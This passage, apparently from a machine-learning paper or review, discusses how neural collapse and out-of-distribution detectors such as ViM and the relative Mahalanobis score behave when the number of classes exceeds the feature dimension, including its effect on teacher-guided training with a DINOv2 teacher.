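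Such a network has too few dimensions for the class means to form an ETF, but each class can still shrink to a point. The classes lose little separation from one another. By the Welch bound, 1,000 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.017, which corresponds to an angle about one degree from a right angle.

The larger loss is the space outside the known classes, which disappears if the class means span all 768 dimensions. ViM can still compute a residual from what lies outside the directions with the most variation, but that residual includes directions that help separate known classes. The separation losses of Wu and colleagues gained little on such networks, probably for the same reason. Detectors that measure distances to class signatures, such as the relative Mahalanobis score, remain usable.

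The same limit would apply to the teacher in teacher-guided training. The DINOv2 network that Yang and colleagues used has 384 feature dimensions. With 385 or more classes, the centred class means could span all of them, and removing those directions would leave the student almost nothing to learn from the teacher.
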